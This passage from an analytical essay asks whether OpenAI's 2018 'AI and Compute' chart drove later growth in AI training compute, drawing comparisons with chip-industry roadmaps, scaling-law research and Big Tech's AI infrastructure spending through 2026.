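If each supplier's chance of being on time rises to 99 percent, the chance that they all are rises to about 90 percent. A supplier that expects the others to be late has good reason to wait, because its own machine will be useless until theirs arrive. A credible common date weakens that reason, so a forecast can speed up an industry without telling any company something new about its own technology.

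Sociologists have described this process more generally. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises about a technology turn into requirements. He and Arie Rip later described expectations as "prospective structures" that people fill in by acting on them. For example, once enough companies expect chips to reach a certain density by a certain year, engineers have to treat that year as a deadline, even if they might otherwise have only hoped to meet it.

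Intel took something like the first step when it presented OpenAI's figure as a customer requirement. But no supplier had to meet a deadline as a result, because "AI and Compute" contained no dated targets and no industry body adopted it.

AI laboratories also had less need for a shared forecast than memory-chip makers did, because a laboratory can double its training compute by buying twice as many of the chips already on sale. A new generation of memory chips requires equipment that does not exist yet. Falling behind also did laboratories less harm. GPT-3 set a record despite falling far short of the 3.4-month trend, while a memory maker that was two years late could lose its market.

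Nvidia's product announcements come closer to the old roadmaps. Axios reported that in March 2025 the company announced its Rubin chip generation and promised that it would be twice as fast as the current one, Blackwell, which was only starting to reach most customers' data centers. Cloud companies can plan buildings and power supplies around a schedule like that, and a promise about the next chip is much more useful to them than a growth rate from 2012 to 2017. But Nvidia sets the schedule alone and only for its own products.

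### Growth after 2018

The record for training compute barely rose in the two years after OpenAI published its analysis, which is evidence against publicity having had a large effect. If rivals had adopted the 3.4-month doubling time as a target, they would presumably have tried hardest to meet it during those two years.

Slower growth doesn't rule out an effect, because growth might have been slower still without the post. If compute had instead doubled every 6.9 months between GPT-3 and Grok 4, rather than every 5.8, Grok 4 would have used only about a third as much. The doubling time of chip complexity also lengthened, from one year to about two, but most historians would not conclude from this that Gordon Moore's forecasts had no influence.

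The slowdown is evidence against one version of the claim, that laboratories treated OpenAI's rate as a requirement and met it. It also leaves less growth to explain. A forecast can encourage people even if they fall short of it, but showing that this happened would require direct evidence.

The laboratories with the most compute had little to learn from the chart. Its three largest systems came from Google or DeepMind, which knew how much compute they had used more accurately than OpenAI could infer from published papers. They would also have known about unpublished projects and future budgets. For Google's managers, the new information in "AI and Compute" was mainly how their use of compute compared with everyone else's.

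The analysis could still have mattered by giving everyone the same number. An executive may privately believe that training runs are growing quickly but hesitate to ask for a large budget if the board has never heard of the trend. A public chart from a respected laboratory makes the request easier to defend. This influence would leave little evidence, since the executive would already have wanted the money and the chart would be one slide among many.

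### Better explanations for the growth

Investors and rivals could test OpenAI's language models for themselves. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote fairly convincing text. GPT-3 had 175 billion and could perform many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Both results suggested that a larger model would be worth building.

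In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI supplied a much stronger numerical argument in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell smoothly as compute increased:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent, provided the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of text well. That reduction is small, but it was predictable over a very wide range of compute, and small reductions in loss often came with useful new abilities. OpenAI's 2018 chart showed how quickly researchers had increased compute, whereas Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much the next increase would reduce the loss. Their estimate was more useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger run.

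The two studies are connected because Amodei worked on both, and his interest in measuring compute may well have led him from the first to the second. But that connection came from what OpenAI's researchers knew and wanted to find out, and it would have existed even if OpenAI had never published the 2018 chart.

ChatGPT then changed the scale of spending. Capital spending by the four biggest cloud companies was just over $200 billion in 2024 and on track to approach $700 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend 700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) put the total for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft since 2023 at $1.1 trillion, with another $745 billion expected in 2026. Most of this spending came at least five years after OpenAI's post and soon after the release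 of ChatGPT, which the companies' own customers were using.

Companies have since committed far more than they have spent. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to Bloomberg figures reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leases that had not yet started made up $1.3 trillion of this, and other orders made up $1.9 trillion. Alphabet alone had committed more than $1 trillion, and Meta more than $800 billion.

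These totals are not annual budgets, since some of the leases run for 30 years. Each company also reports its commitments differently, and some of the money has nothing to do with data centers. The totals don't show how much computing will go to training either. However, the long contracts partly serve the purpose that roadmaps once served for chipmakers, because a construction firm or power company with a signed lease doesn't need to believe a forecast about AI.

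Alphabet's commitments had risen nearly eightfold in a year, equivalent to doubling about every four months. That rate is close to OpenAI's 2018 figure, but there is no reason to think that one caused the other. Similar growth rates are easy to find when spending starts from a low base.

Executives and analysts usually give commercial reasons for this spending. The analyst Thill told Fortune (2026) that the big technology companies were in "a game of leapfrog". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compared the spending to the early years of its cloud business, when the company invested well before demand caught up, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said the company would keep investing to support its main business and its newer AI projects, Stanciuc reported. These reasons concern competitors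 and customers, and none depends on how quickly training runs grew before 2018. Public statements can leave out a lot, though, so they are only moderate evidence of what executives discussed in private.

Revenue better explains why the spending could continue than why it began. The Next Web reported that revenue at the big cloud companies was growing, but more slowly than capital spending. The build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that more cash is going out than coming in after investment. They are therefore betting on future demand, but by 2026 they could base their expectations on current sales and the performance of several generations of models.

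### The case for a real effect

If the analysis made a material difference, it most likely did so in 2019, while Altman was negotiating with Microsoft. The scaling-laws paper, GPT-3 and ChatGPT did not exist yet. OpenAI had its Dota program, GPT-2 and the chart, which it linked to when it announced its for-profit arm.

Even a small effect on the timing of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI could have had large consequences. The $1 billion deal gave OpenAI money and computers before it trained GPT-3, which eventually led to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT set off the race to build data centers. Between 2024 and 2026, the big cloud companies' capital spending doubled about every 13 months. At that rate, if the chart helped to bring the deal forward by one month, and everything after it also came a month earlier, their 2026 spending would be about $35 billion higher as a result.

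The chart also changed how some readers thought about AI. *On AI and Compute*, an online essay, says the finding was astonishing and at first seemed to be evidence that powerful AI was closer than people believed. Readers like this did not control large budgets, but some people who came to expect rapid progress may have gone to work at AI laboratories or invested in them. OpenAI wanted the analysis to reach decision-makers, and some of them probably acted on it.

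Hernandez himself thought a chipmaker could use the graph to persuade investors, but he did not say that anyone had raised money that way.

### The case for a negligible one

The argument that publicity helped sustain the trend depends on a long series of events, starting with someone increasing a large budget because of the chart. That first step is the weakest, because the same person could also look at AlphaGo Zero, the Dota program or GPT-2, and working systems are usually more persuasive than a trend line. OpenAI could also have shown Microsoft the chart privately, in which case publishing it made no difference to the deal.

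The knock-on effects are also uncertain, because a small delay in 2019 might not have led to an equal delay in 2026. If Microsoft had invested a month later, OpenAI might have made up the time, or another laboratory might have released a successful chatbot first. Google, for example, already had large language models and more computing power than OpenAI.

The testimony in Musk's lawsuit about what OpenAI told Microsoft is also weak evidence that publishing the analysis helped sustain the trend. OpenAI did give Microsoft the central argument of "AI and Compute", that more computing would bring more powerful systems. But its leaders had believed this since at least the summer of 2017, and they would have told Microsoft so whether or not they had published a doubling time.
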